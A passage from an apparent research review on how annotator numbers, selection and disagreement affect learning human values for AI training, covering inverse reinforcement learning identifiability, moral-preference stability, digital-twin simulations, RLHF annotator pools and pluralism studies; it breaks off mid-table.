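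Some participants may have held the published view but not shown it in their answers, because they misread a question or moved a slider slightly the wrong way. McManus and colleagues ran four more experiments to reduce such errors. They let some participants practise with the scale, see all the cases before judging, judge more closely matched cases, or decline to use the scale. The share who fitted the pattern stayed between 17% and 27%. Noise alone could explain the original figures only if it spoiled nearly half the answers to each comparison, which seems unlikely but isn't impossible. This is Senn's problem of distinguishing real differences between people from variation in each person's own answers. Solving it requires asking the same people to make each kind of judgement many times.

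Reports on what annotators prefer could easily state how many individuals fit the average pattern, as well as the average itself. Speelman and McGann (2020) recommend such counts in *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data About the Pervasiveness of Behavior*. In their invented example, the average improvement in test scores was highly significant, although 6 of the 50 people got worse.

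### More people or more labels

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who collect ratings of AI answers typically get three to five per item and often keep no record of who gave which rating. Even five ratings can miss a large minority view. If 30% of the public would call a conversation unsafe, five randomly chosen raters will all call it safe 17% of the time.

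Pandita and colleagues simulated two models that imitate human raters, one that reproduced the raters' judgements faithfully and one with 30% of its answers scrambled. They wanted to know how many human ratings an evaluation would need to show that the faithful model was better. The simulations used real data, including 350 conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety, and social media comments rated for toxicity in batches of 20.

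They also compared two ways of simulating the raters. In one, they drew new raters separately for each item, as if nobody rated more than one. In the other, they kept track of raters who judged several items. The table gives the smallest total number of ratings that produced a significant result, with the best number of ratings per item in brackets:

| Items and what the evaluation compares | Raters drawn separately for each item | Raters tracked across items |
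|---|---|---|
| Conversations, most common rating | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
| Conversations, full spread of ratings | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| Comments, most common rating | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Comments, full spread of ratings | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |

Accounting for who gave each rating never made the task easier, and for the comments it required two to five times as many ratings. A strict rater is strict about every item, so adding items doesn't average out that strictness. Ignoring differences between raters is the same mistake as counting comparisons but not annotators.

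The best way to spend a ratings budget also depends on what the developer wants to know. For the comments, one rating per comment was best for comparing the most common ratings, but comparing the full spread of ratings took 20 per comment. With 1,000 ratings of conversations, the best plan for comparing the full spread was to have 100 people rate each of only 10 conversations. These budgets assume a large, simulated difference between models. When the simulated difference was smaller, with only 20% of the answers scrambled, the evaluations usually needed more ratings.

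*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) seems to give the opposite advice. It studies how to rank competing systems so that a second evaluation would produce the same order. For a fixed budget, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The two results are probably compatible. If the same people rate every system, their strictness affects all the systems alike and largely cancels out of the ranking, but the choice of documents still matters. The study also had at most three ratings per document, so it couldn't test the effect of collecting 40 or 100.

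A developer who wants to know which of two answers is generally better can therefore spend most of the budget on more items. Measuring how much the public disagrees about a moral question takes many more people per item, and they need to be randomly sampled.

### Measurements that would settle the disagreement

Much of the disagreement about small groups is about the size of τ² for the decisions an AI has to make. Researchers could estimate τ² by asking a random sample of people the same questions twice, a few weeks apart so that they are less likely to remember their answers. On the truth-or-comfort scale, the squared difference between two answers averages 2σ², or 800, when they come from the same person, and 2(σ² + τ²), or 1,250, when they come from different people. Half the gap between those averages is τ², which is 225. With 500 people answering twice, the estimate would typically be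 off by about 30.

For yes-or-no questions, researchers could compare how often two strangers agree with how often a person repeats their own earlier answer. Suppose people repeat their own answer 90% of the time. If strangers agree 88% of the time, recruiting more people will add little. If strangers agree only 52% of the time, as they do when the public splits 60 to 40, studying one person more closely won't reveal what the rest want.

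The choice of questions would largely determine the result. Surveys that ask whether honesty or freedom is important will overstate the agreement that an AI can use. Personality questionnaires may understate it, because a statement that everyone accepts doesn't distinguish people and so tends to be left out. Krueger and Clement, for instance, left out statements that more than 80% or fewer than 20% of people agreed with. A fair test would draw its questions at random from the conflicts that come up when people use an AI, and report τ² for each kind of conflict. Rare conflicts with serious consequences, such as whether to break a confidence to prevent a suicide, would need a separate sample, because a random draw from everyday requests would contain hardly any of them.

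## Whether close observation of one person reveals that person's values

Researchers can measure how much people's values differ only if they can find out what each person values. This is easy in the truth-or-comfort example, because Ruth reports a number between 0 and 100. An AI that watched her would have to infer her values from her choices, and even a complete record of someone's choices can be consistent with very different values.

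### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to every action in every situation, and a program learns to earn as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) showed how to describe all the reward functions that would make an observed behaviour the best possible. There are always many, including one that gives zero to everything and so makes all behaviours equally good.

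More plausible reward functions can also be impossible to tell apart. Suppose Ruth asks for a blunt review of her manuscript 75% of the time. She may enjoy frankness, or she may hate it but want the better manuscript it will give her tomorrow. Let *x* be how much more she enjoys the blunt review than the gentle one tonight, and *y* how much better off it leaves her tomorrow. If tomorrow counts 90% as much as today, the blunt review leads by

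*x* + 0.9*y*

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 75% chance means a lead of 1.1 points. The values *x* = 1.1 and *y* = 0 fit that lead, and so do *x* = −3.4 and *y* = 5. The difference matters if an AI can fix the manuscript without showing Ruth a review. In the second case she hates frankness, so this would help her a lot, but in the first the AI would be taking away the only part she liked. Watching her for longer would measure the 75% more precisely, but it would not determine *x* and *y* separately.

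*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) calculates how much of a person's reward function stays unknown even if the observer knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each situation. With *n* situations and *k* actions, the reward function contains *n* × *k* numbers. The person's choices supply only *n* × (*k* − 1) of them, because the action probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. With ten situations and three actions, 10 of the 30 numbers stay unknown.

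### What has to vary

To fill the gap, the observer must see choices made with the same reward function but a different discount rate, which is the weight someone gives to the future, or in a setting where actions have different consequences. Suppose a more impatient person shared Ruth's *x* and *y* but counted tomorrow only half as much as today. That person would still choose the blunt review 75% of the time if *x* were 1.1 and *y* were 0, but only 29% of the time if *x* were −3.4 and *y* were 5. The observer could also change the consequences for Ruth herself by offering her reviews of a book already in print, which no review can improve. She would then choose the blunt one 75% of the time with the first pair of values and 3% with the second.

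Cao and colleagues proved that observing two people with the same reward function is enough to identify it, apart from a constant added to every reward, if their discount rates or the consequences of their actions differ in the right way. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) gave a test for this in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the test, *T*₁(*a*) and *T*₂(*a*) are matrices of the probabilities that action *a* takes the first and second person from one situation to another, γ₁ and γ₂ are their discount rates, and *I* is the identity matrix. For every action, the observer puts *I* − γ₁*T*₁(*a*) beside *I* − γ₂*T*₂(*a*), then stacks the results into one large matrix. The reward function is identifiable exactly when this matrix has rank 2*n* − 1, where *n* is the number of situations, because it then contains enough independent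 equations to determine everything except the constant.

If only the discount rates differ, the actions must also lead to different enough situations, because a developer can't learn how someone values the future from choices that never affect what happens next. Inferring the reward is easier if the developer can assume that it is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as truth and comfort, because there are fewer numbers to find.

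Some of what people value stays hidden however many of them the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues prove this for situations that include an exogenous variable, one that nobody's actions affect, such as the weather. If Ruth were 5 points happier on every sunny day, she would make the same choices, since she can't make the sun shine. This seldom matters to an AI that faces the same limits as she does, and Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which an AI can act well in a new environment without knowing the whole reward function. But a powerful AI might control things that none of the people it observed could change, and their behaviour would not reveal how much they cared about those things.

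The results for two people also require them to share one reward function. Ruth and Tom don't, so comparing them would not separate *x* from *y* for either. To learn the values of someone who may be unlike everyone else, the observer has to vary that person's own circumstances. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that an observer who could place a person in any environment would need few environments, a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. The paper sets aside the scale of the rewards as a superficial ambiguity, because doubling all of Ruth's rewards changes none of her choices. That ambiguity is harmless if the AI serves only Ruth, but a developer who wants to add her rewards to Tom's needs a common scale.

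### Goals or irrationality

All these results assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes. Suppose Ruth always asks for blunt reviews in the morning and gentle ones late at night. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split any explanation of such behaviour into a reward function, which covers what the person wants, and a planner, which covers how those wants turn into actions. Several combinations fit Ruth perfectly:

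| Explanation | Wants in the morning | Wants at night | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness gets the better of her | Blunt review | Blunt review | Well in the morning, badly at night |
| She always chooses well | Blunt review | Gentle review | Picks what she wants |
| She always chooses badly | Gentle review | Blunt review | Picks what she doesn't want |
| She doesn't care | Neither | Neither | Follows a fixed habit |

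If Ruth chooses gentle reviews at night, an AI that blamed tiredness would give her blunt ones, while an AI that thought she always chose well would give her gentle ones. Observing her in new situations won't show which AI is right, because for any reward function there is some planner that produces exactly what she does. Whatever the AI does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

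Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several explanations, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. For any explanation that fits Ruth's behaviour, including a sensible one, the program must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour. A few more lines of code turn this information into an empty explanation, either that she wants whatever she does or that she would do the same whatever she wanted. These empty explanations are therefore always close to the shortest available. The reverse of the sensible explanation, that Ruth wants the opposite and always acts against her own wishes, is almost as short as the sensible one because it adds little more than two minus signs to the program.

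Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the empty ones because it has to include how strong each human bias is in each case. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument depends somewhat on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short, although such a language would have the answer built in.

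People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about how human minds work, and that someone has to supply these assumptions to an AI because it can't derive them from behaviour alone. Armstrong later proposed looking for them in the comparisons people make in their heads. Someone who avoids a dark alley for fear of a mugging is comparing two imagined outcomes, and that comparison shows what the person is trying to avoid.

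An AI might also pick up these assumptions from what people write about each other. Either way, close study of one person would depend on what other people think. If Ruth's friends would all say that tiredness makes her act against her own preferences, the AI could follow their judgement, but people from another culture might disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. So even a developer who observes only Ruth must decide whose assumptions to use, and a few people's assumptions may be as unrepresentative as their preferences.

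### The same moral question, ten times

A more practical difficulty is that people change their answers to the same question. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in characteristics such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Each participant judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs, with the patients and their characteristics reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognise them.

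In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. On the three pairs that nearly everyone agreed on, participants made their usual choice over 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Two answers from the same person match less often than that, because either could be the unusual one. On the pair that divided people most evenly, two answers from the same participant matched about 80% of the time, while answers from two different people matched only about half the time. Each participant's choices were therefore far from random, but even a perfect record of them would have been little help in predicting someone else's.

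The reversals don't seem to come mainly from carelessness. Participants took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, and they reversed themselves more often when they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. This makes their values harder to learn, because close calls reveal the most about how someone weighs one consideration against another, but people repeat them least reliably.

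Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Predictions from models of the same person in different sessions matched about 80% of the time, only about 6 percentage points more than predictions from models of different people. This comparison understates how consistent people are, because each single-session model was fitted to at most 60 choices, while the models of different people were fitted to choices from all their sessions. Even when the researchers generated choices from a rule that never changed, the predictions of single-session models matched only 88% of the time.

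In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients, and more often when some differences favored one patient and some favored the other. Networks trained on one participant's answers had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent. A language model trained on everyone's answers did worse than these networks for every group, even the least consistent.

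### Noise or a change of mind

How often someone makes each choice doesn't show why their choices vary. Suppose one participant chooses patient A in the first five sessions and patient B in the last five, while another switches at random and also chooses each patient five times. The first has probably changed her mind, while the second probably has no settled view.

Keswani and colleagues found that models of a participant's sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (correlation −0.12). If reversals were pure noise, two answers would be as likely to match after a week as after a day. The weak correlation therefore suggests mostly fluctuation with a little lasting change, at least over the week or so that the study covered. People might change much more over several years.

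Asking the same question several times would reduce the noise. If someone makes her usual choice 86% of the time, the majority of three answers will match it 95% of the time, and the majority of five 98%. But if she has changed her mind, the majority over the whole period may reflect a view she no longer holds, and the observer would have to decide which of her choices to count.

Participants whose choices were more consistent came to rely more heavily on whichever characteristic mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they really thought, in which case an AI should follow their later choices. Or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case their earlier choices are better evidence. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers can't distinguish these possibilities from choices alone and need people's reasons too.

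People's accounts of their reasons don't always match their choices, though. The most consistent participants based their decisions on few characteristics but said that more mattered. Ruth might say that she weighs ten considerations when only two affect what she does. An AI would need to know whether the other eight are values she fails to act on or things she mentions because they sound right, so it again faces the problem of separating goals from irrationality.

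### Simulating a thousand people

A long interview at least gives people a chance to explain themselves. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI voice interviewer to ask 1,052 US adults about their life stories and their views on society, for about two hours each. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer a set of questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart.

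The study became known for its result on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. The simulated people matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this is a ratio, not a raw rate of agreement, and that simulations given only demographic information scored about 70% on the same scale.

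Park and colleagues later repeated the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The right-hand column divides each result by participants' own consistency:

| How each answer was predicted | Answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
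| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The participant's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A program that always gave the most common answer would score 75% on the relative scale, so most of the 87% comes from people's similarities. The interview closed half of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency, and the interview and survey answers together closed two thirds. That is still a real gain, since demographic information closed only about a twentieth of the gap.

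A simulation can predict a person's answers more accurately than her own earlier answers do. Someone who gives her usual answer to yes-or-no questions 88% of the time will match her own earlier answers only 79% of the time, because either answer may differ from her usual one. A simulation that always gave her usual answers would match her 88% of the time, which is more than 100% on the relative scale. A score close to 100% therefore doesn't mean that there is nothing left to learn about her.

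### Digital twins on new questions

A simulation that imitates a particular person is often called a digital twin. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins more severely in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built each twin from a person's answers to over 500 questions about personality, thinking and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people, on subjects such as hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation, and compared each person's answers with the twin's.

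Peng and colleagues scored accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between a person's real answer and the simulated one, as a share of the scale. The twins scored 0.748, simulations given only demographic information scored 0.746, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629. Across people, the correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged only 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. The correlations were lower on political questions and on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable than another. People's values often conflict on these subjects.

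The twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of 164 measures. On average, their answers were closer to those of the demographic simulations than to those of the people they imitated. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. A developer who consulted twins instead of people would therefore understate disagreement and serve some groups worse than others.

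Park and colleagues checked for the same faults in their later simulations. Simulations built from both interviews and survey answers agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a simulation that had no personal information 64%. Those built from demographics alone agreed with the person 61% of the time and with the uninformed simulation 75%. The richer simulations still understated how much people differ, but by less than half as much. Park's simulations used a newer model than the twins did, but Peng and colleagues had gained little by switching models, so the questions probably explain much of the difference from the twins' results. The General Social Survey asks about lasting attitudes and circumstances that often come up in a life story, while the twins had to predict reactions to things their originals had never discussed.

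### Watching what people do

More observation of the same kind would probably add little to these simulations. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each two-hour interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining material, about 24 minutes, gave the model most of the benefit of the full interview.

Other errors need a different kind of evidence. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7, and their twins answer 3 and 5. The twins' ratings are in the right order, but each is a point too high. A few direct answers on the same scale would reveal the error and let the developer correct it, while another hour of interviewing about a person's childhood probably would not.

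The simulations failed most clearly at predicting how participants would divide real money in five economic games, such as choosing how much to give to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations based on two-hour interviews and survey answers missed a person's choice by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by only 0.21, so their inconsistency can't explain the failure, and watching a person play once would have predicted their choices better than the simulations did.

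To predict how Ruth will share money, an AI should therefore watch her do it several times, with different amounts at stake. It could then predict her choices well. But if she keeps most of the money and later says she ought to have given more, her behaviour and her words suggest different values. Watching her share money again would not show which of these values the AI should act on.

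## What language models learned from small groups of annotators

Developers began training AI systems on people's choices long before anyone had measured how well such choices reveal values. They used the choices of people they could hire, and sometimes their own.

### From one researcher to forty contractors

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled up the method later used to train chatbots. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. With 700 of these comparisons per task, the program learned eight robot tasks nearly as well as programs trained on the true score. Contractors made the comparisons for six of the tasks, and an author made them for the other two because time was short. The researchers also taught a hopping robot to do backflips,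 using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of work.

One person could teach these tasks because almost anyone would have judged the clips the same way, so the between-person variance was close to zero. For one robot, the only instruction was that it should move to the right as fast as possible. The experiments tested whether a person could teach a machine a goal, not whether other people would have chosen that goal.

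Language models needed feedback on vaguer goals. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT. They kept the team small to stay in close contact with people who did the work full-time. Of the 19 contractors who answered an anonymous survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. To save money, the researchers usually asked only one contractor to judge each comparison, so disagreement between contractors can't be measured in most of the data.

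At Anthropic, a few people did most of the work. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data when the researchers reviewed their most productive workers. If each of the 20 supplied 4% of the answers to the truth-or-comfort question, the typical error about the public mean could not fall below

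15 × √(20 × 0.04²) ≈ 2.7 points

no matter how many other people shared the remaining 20%. About 31 people who answered equally often would do as well. That calculation assumes random selection, but Anthropic invited experienced US workers from Mechanical Turk and kept those who wrote the most sophisticated and varied conversations, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

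Some of what the models learned came from the task itself. When crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses, the instructions told them to choose the more harmful of two. Their choices showed the model what to avoid but not how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request. Many early versions recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Hiring a thousand more people to follow the same instructions would probably not have changed this.

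### Learning the annotators' habits

A model can also learn the quirks of the people who produce its data. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets of language problems written by crowdworkers. In one, OpenBookQA, a single worker wrote 24% of the multiple-choice questions. If this worker usually made the correct answer the longest, a model could do well on the worker's other questions by picking the longest answer, without understanding them.

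To test for this, Geva and colleagues trained models on the questions from all but five less productive workers, then tested them on those five workers' questions. They repeated this with five different groups and compared the results with random splits of the data. In OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower for every group. In the other two datasets, it fell in about half the cases, by up to 10 points in CommonsenseQA and up to 5 in MNLI.

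To test whether the new workers had simply written harder questions, the researchers took one productive worker at a time and moved 10% to 30% of that worker's questions into the training data. Accuracy on the worker's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which means that the model had needed training examples from that writer. Accuracy hardly changed in MNLI, which had 380 writers and about 400,000 examples.

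These workers wrote questions instead of judging answers, and a choice between two texts reflects less of the person who made it than a whole written question does. The drop for reward models could therefore be much smaller, but developers can find out only by testing them on judgments from people who contributed no training data.

### Where a small group was enough

Ouyang and colleagues ran such a test by dividing their contractors into five groups and training reward models on four of them to predict the choices of the fifth. The models were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose choices they had been trained on. Guessing would score 50%, so the models' advantage over chance was about an eighth smaller for new people. The researchers also hired contractors who had not been screened and had supplied no training data. These contractors preferred InstructGPT to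 the older GPT-3 about as often as the training contractors did.

The model Anthropic trained on its crowdworkers' choices also generalized beyond those choices. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which Anthropic had published earlier, the model picked the better answer 86% of the time. People who took the same test averaged 75%.

Both results mostly concern requests on which people want similar things. If a user asks for a summary in two paragraphs, nearly everyone will prefer an answer with two paragraphs. Only 1.1% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model asked for a moral judgement. The new contractors also came from the same two companies as the old ones. The experiment is good evidence that 40 people can stand in for similar people on everyday tasks, but it doesn't show much about people with different values.

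### Whose opinions the models gave

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 questions from US opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability each model gave to an answer with how often the public, and 60 groups within it, chose that answer.

Their score depends on how far apart the answers are. Suppose a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group picks the first. A model that always picks the second is one step away out of a possible three, so it scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. A model that always picks the last scores 0.

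On most topics, the models agreed with the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Training on human feedback seemed to make the match worse. Here are the scores for two OpenAI models, davinci, which had learned only from internet text, and text-davinci-003, which had also learned from human feedback:

| Political group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
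|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people, although the newer model matched everyone less well than the older one did, even liberals. The match worsened most for conservatives. One reason is that the newer model tended to put nearly all its probability on a single answer, such as over 99% on approval of Joe Biden, whereas people in any real group disagree somewhat. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group improved the match only modestly.

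The annotators are not solely responsible for this result, because the two models differed in more than their feedback, and researchers' instructions and internet text also influence what a model says. Both models are also old. Still, the comparison shows that training on people's preferences can leave a model less like the public than before.

### When a few people choose for everyone

The PRISM dataset, which researchers have used to test personalised reward models, allows a more direct test of how the choice of annotators matters. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited English speakers from around the world, including about 300 people each from Britain and the US, sampled to roughly match the census. Participants talked to 21 language models about subjects of their choice, often controversial ones, and rated up to four answers to each opening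 message on a scale of 1 to 100.

Before the conversations, participants also rated how much various qualities matter in a model. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Matching the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. This helps explain why InstructGPT could please new contractors even if people disagree widely about values.

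Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose a model for everyone. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from a national sample, picked the model those people rated highest on average, and calculated how much everyone else would like it. In other draws, all 100 people were men, or white, or aged 45 and over. The researchers repeated the draws many times for both countries.

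Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the public liked less. In the United States, 100 men made worse choices for the public than 100 people from the whole sample. Groups of 100 white people chose slightly differently from mixed groups. Their choices left the public better off on average, but left people who were not white worse off. Most of the sample was white, so gains for white participants could outweigh losses for the rest.

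Even the most popular model gave participants' favorite answer less than half the time. When US participants saw its answer beside three others, they rated it highest 45% of the time, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random.

The participants also disagreed about which models were best. One model ranked seven places lower among people in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences must be chance, because even random groups of 100 spread their preferences fairly evenly over the top ten models. The experiment probably understates the effect a badly chosen group could have, since a group could only pick one of 21 finished models. A group that trains a model can push it towards answers that none of the 21 would have given.

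### More variety among people than among models

Annotators can express a preference only if one of the answers they are shown satisfies it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone telling a chatbot about a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, religious annotators have to pick one, and the data will show no disagreement.

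To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers to everyday requests, such as requests for travel recommendations or writing help. The researchers had selected some answers to express traditional or secular values, and others to emphasise security or self-expression. They scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 on the relevant scale and averaged each person's scores. They then asked 21 language models the same questions and had another model score the replies.

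People's scores spread widely around the middle in every country. In English, the scores of all 21 models fell almost entirely in the corner for secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of people's scores lay in the region the models occupied. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some leaned towards tradition and security.

The survey somewhat exaggerates how much people differ, because each person's score averages only a few choices. Each participant saw 20 of the 60 requests, of which about 14 concerned these two scales, or roughly seven per scale if they divided evenly. If everyone had the same taste and was equally likely to pick each of the three kinds of answer, their scores would still vary with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this noise can't explain why the models' scores were so far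 from the middle of the human ones.

The models gave similar answers, which limited what annotators could teach them. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one of the four expressed traditional values only 15% of the time and security values 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tried four common ways of adapting a model and found that none could reliably teach preferences for these values from the answers in PRISM, even though 21 different models had written them.

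When the researchers instead asked one model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, the two figures rose to 60% and 53%. Training on such answers worked better than training on independent answers from all 21 models. The researchers then collected 233,319 comparisons of answers written this way. Adding a religious annotator to a small group may therefore achieve little unless the answers include one that a religious person would prefer.

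### Changing the raters and the way of counting them

The studies described so far either compared finished models or let people choose among them. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained models on different groups' feedback. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to questions about gender. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. People who rated the same answer gave different scores about 85% of the time.

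The researchers then trained seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. They used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a language model from comparisons without a separate reward model. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' feedback scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

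These effects were consistent but small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between training on women's feedback and training on men's. Members of the same group also disagreed considerably, so asking one or two women would not reveal what women in general consider toxic.

What the researchers did with disagreements mattered more:

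| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but the methods they compared also used different amounts of data. Their raters agreed completely on only about 15% of the 1,761 answers (some 260), so the last method had very little to learn from. Comparing averages with majority votes gives better evidence, since both reduce each answer's ratings to one. If two people find an answer harmless and a third finds it very toxic, the average reflects the third person's rating, whereas a majority vote ignores it.

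It is also unclear whose standard of toxicity the table uses. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its training data reflects particular people's views of toxicity. A lower score means that GPT-4o-mini rated the model as less toxic, and other people might disagree. Scores from a random sample of the public, reported separately for each group, would show which groups preferred each model.

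### From many raters to a few authors

Developers have since replaced part of this human work with ratings from models. *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used AI feedback for harmlessness. People write a list of principles, and a model picks which of two answers follows them better. Developers then train the assistant on these choices, much as they did with annotators' choices.

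A model can produce a million ratings from one page of principles, but the page may reflect the views of only a few people. Authors who work for the same company are hardly a random sample of the public. Even if five people wrote the principle about bluntness and their views were a random sample, their average would typically miss the public mean by 15/√5, or 6.7 points, however many ratings the model produced.

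Anthropic's January 2026 constitution gives its writers this kind of influence. Listing Claude models among the contributors doesn't necessarily add independent points of view, because those models had already learned from Anthropic's earlier choices. But the writers don't fully control how a model applies a word like "respectful", because the model also draws on what it has learned from millions of people's writing. If it interprets the word in the secular way that Zhang and colleagues found in English, the result may be narrower than the writers intended.

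OpenAI's public consultation in 2025 involved many more people, but their influence depended on what passed the company's internal review. Cases where the public and the reviewers disagreed would be the most informative. If the reviewers usually prevailed, OpenAI mainly learned where the public already agreed with it.

Written principles have an advantage over a reward model because anyone can read them and object to a particular sentence. Kirk and colleagues asked each PRISM participant to write instructions for an AI, and factual accuracy, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness came up often. A developer could check which of these common requests its own principles leave out. That would reveal missing principles, but probably not how people would resolve a conflict between two principles they accept.

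### Training on a few people and testing on strangers

The most direct way to find out how many people a developer needs is to train models on the preferences of groups of different sizes and test them on people outside those groups. Ouyang and colleagues tested on new people but did not vary the size of the group. Kirk and colleagues varied both the size and the selection of their groups, but those groups chose among existing models. An experiment could combine training and testing on new people with varying the groups.

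Researchers would first set aside a large random sample of the public as the strangers. They would then train models on groups of *k* other people, with *k* running from 1 to 300. Some groups would be random, and others would consist of volunteers, contractors who passed a screening test, or the developer's own staff. Every group would supply 3,000 answers in total, so that larger groups did not also have more data. The researchers would repeat each condition with many different groups, because the result of training on one person depends heavily on who that person is.

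The truth-or-comfort example gives an idea of what they might find. Suppose volunteers average 62 against the public's 50 and vary as much as everyone else. The typical error about the public mean is then

√(*b*² + 225/*k* + 400/3,000)

where *b* is 0 for a random group and 12 for volunteers:

| People (*k*) | Chosen at random | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
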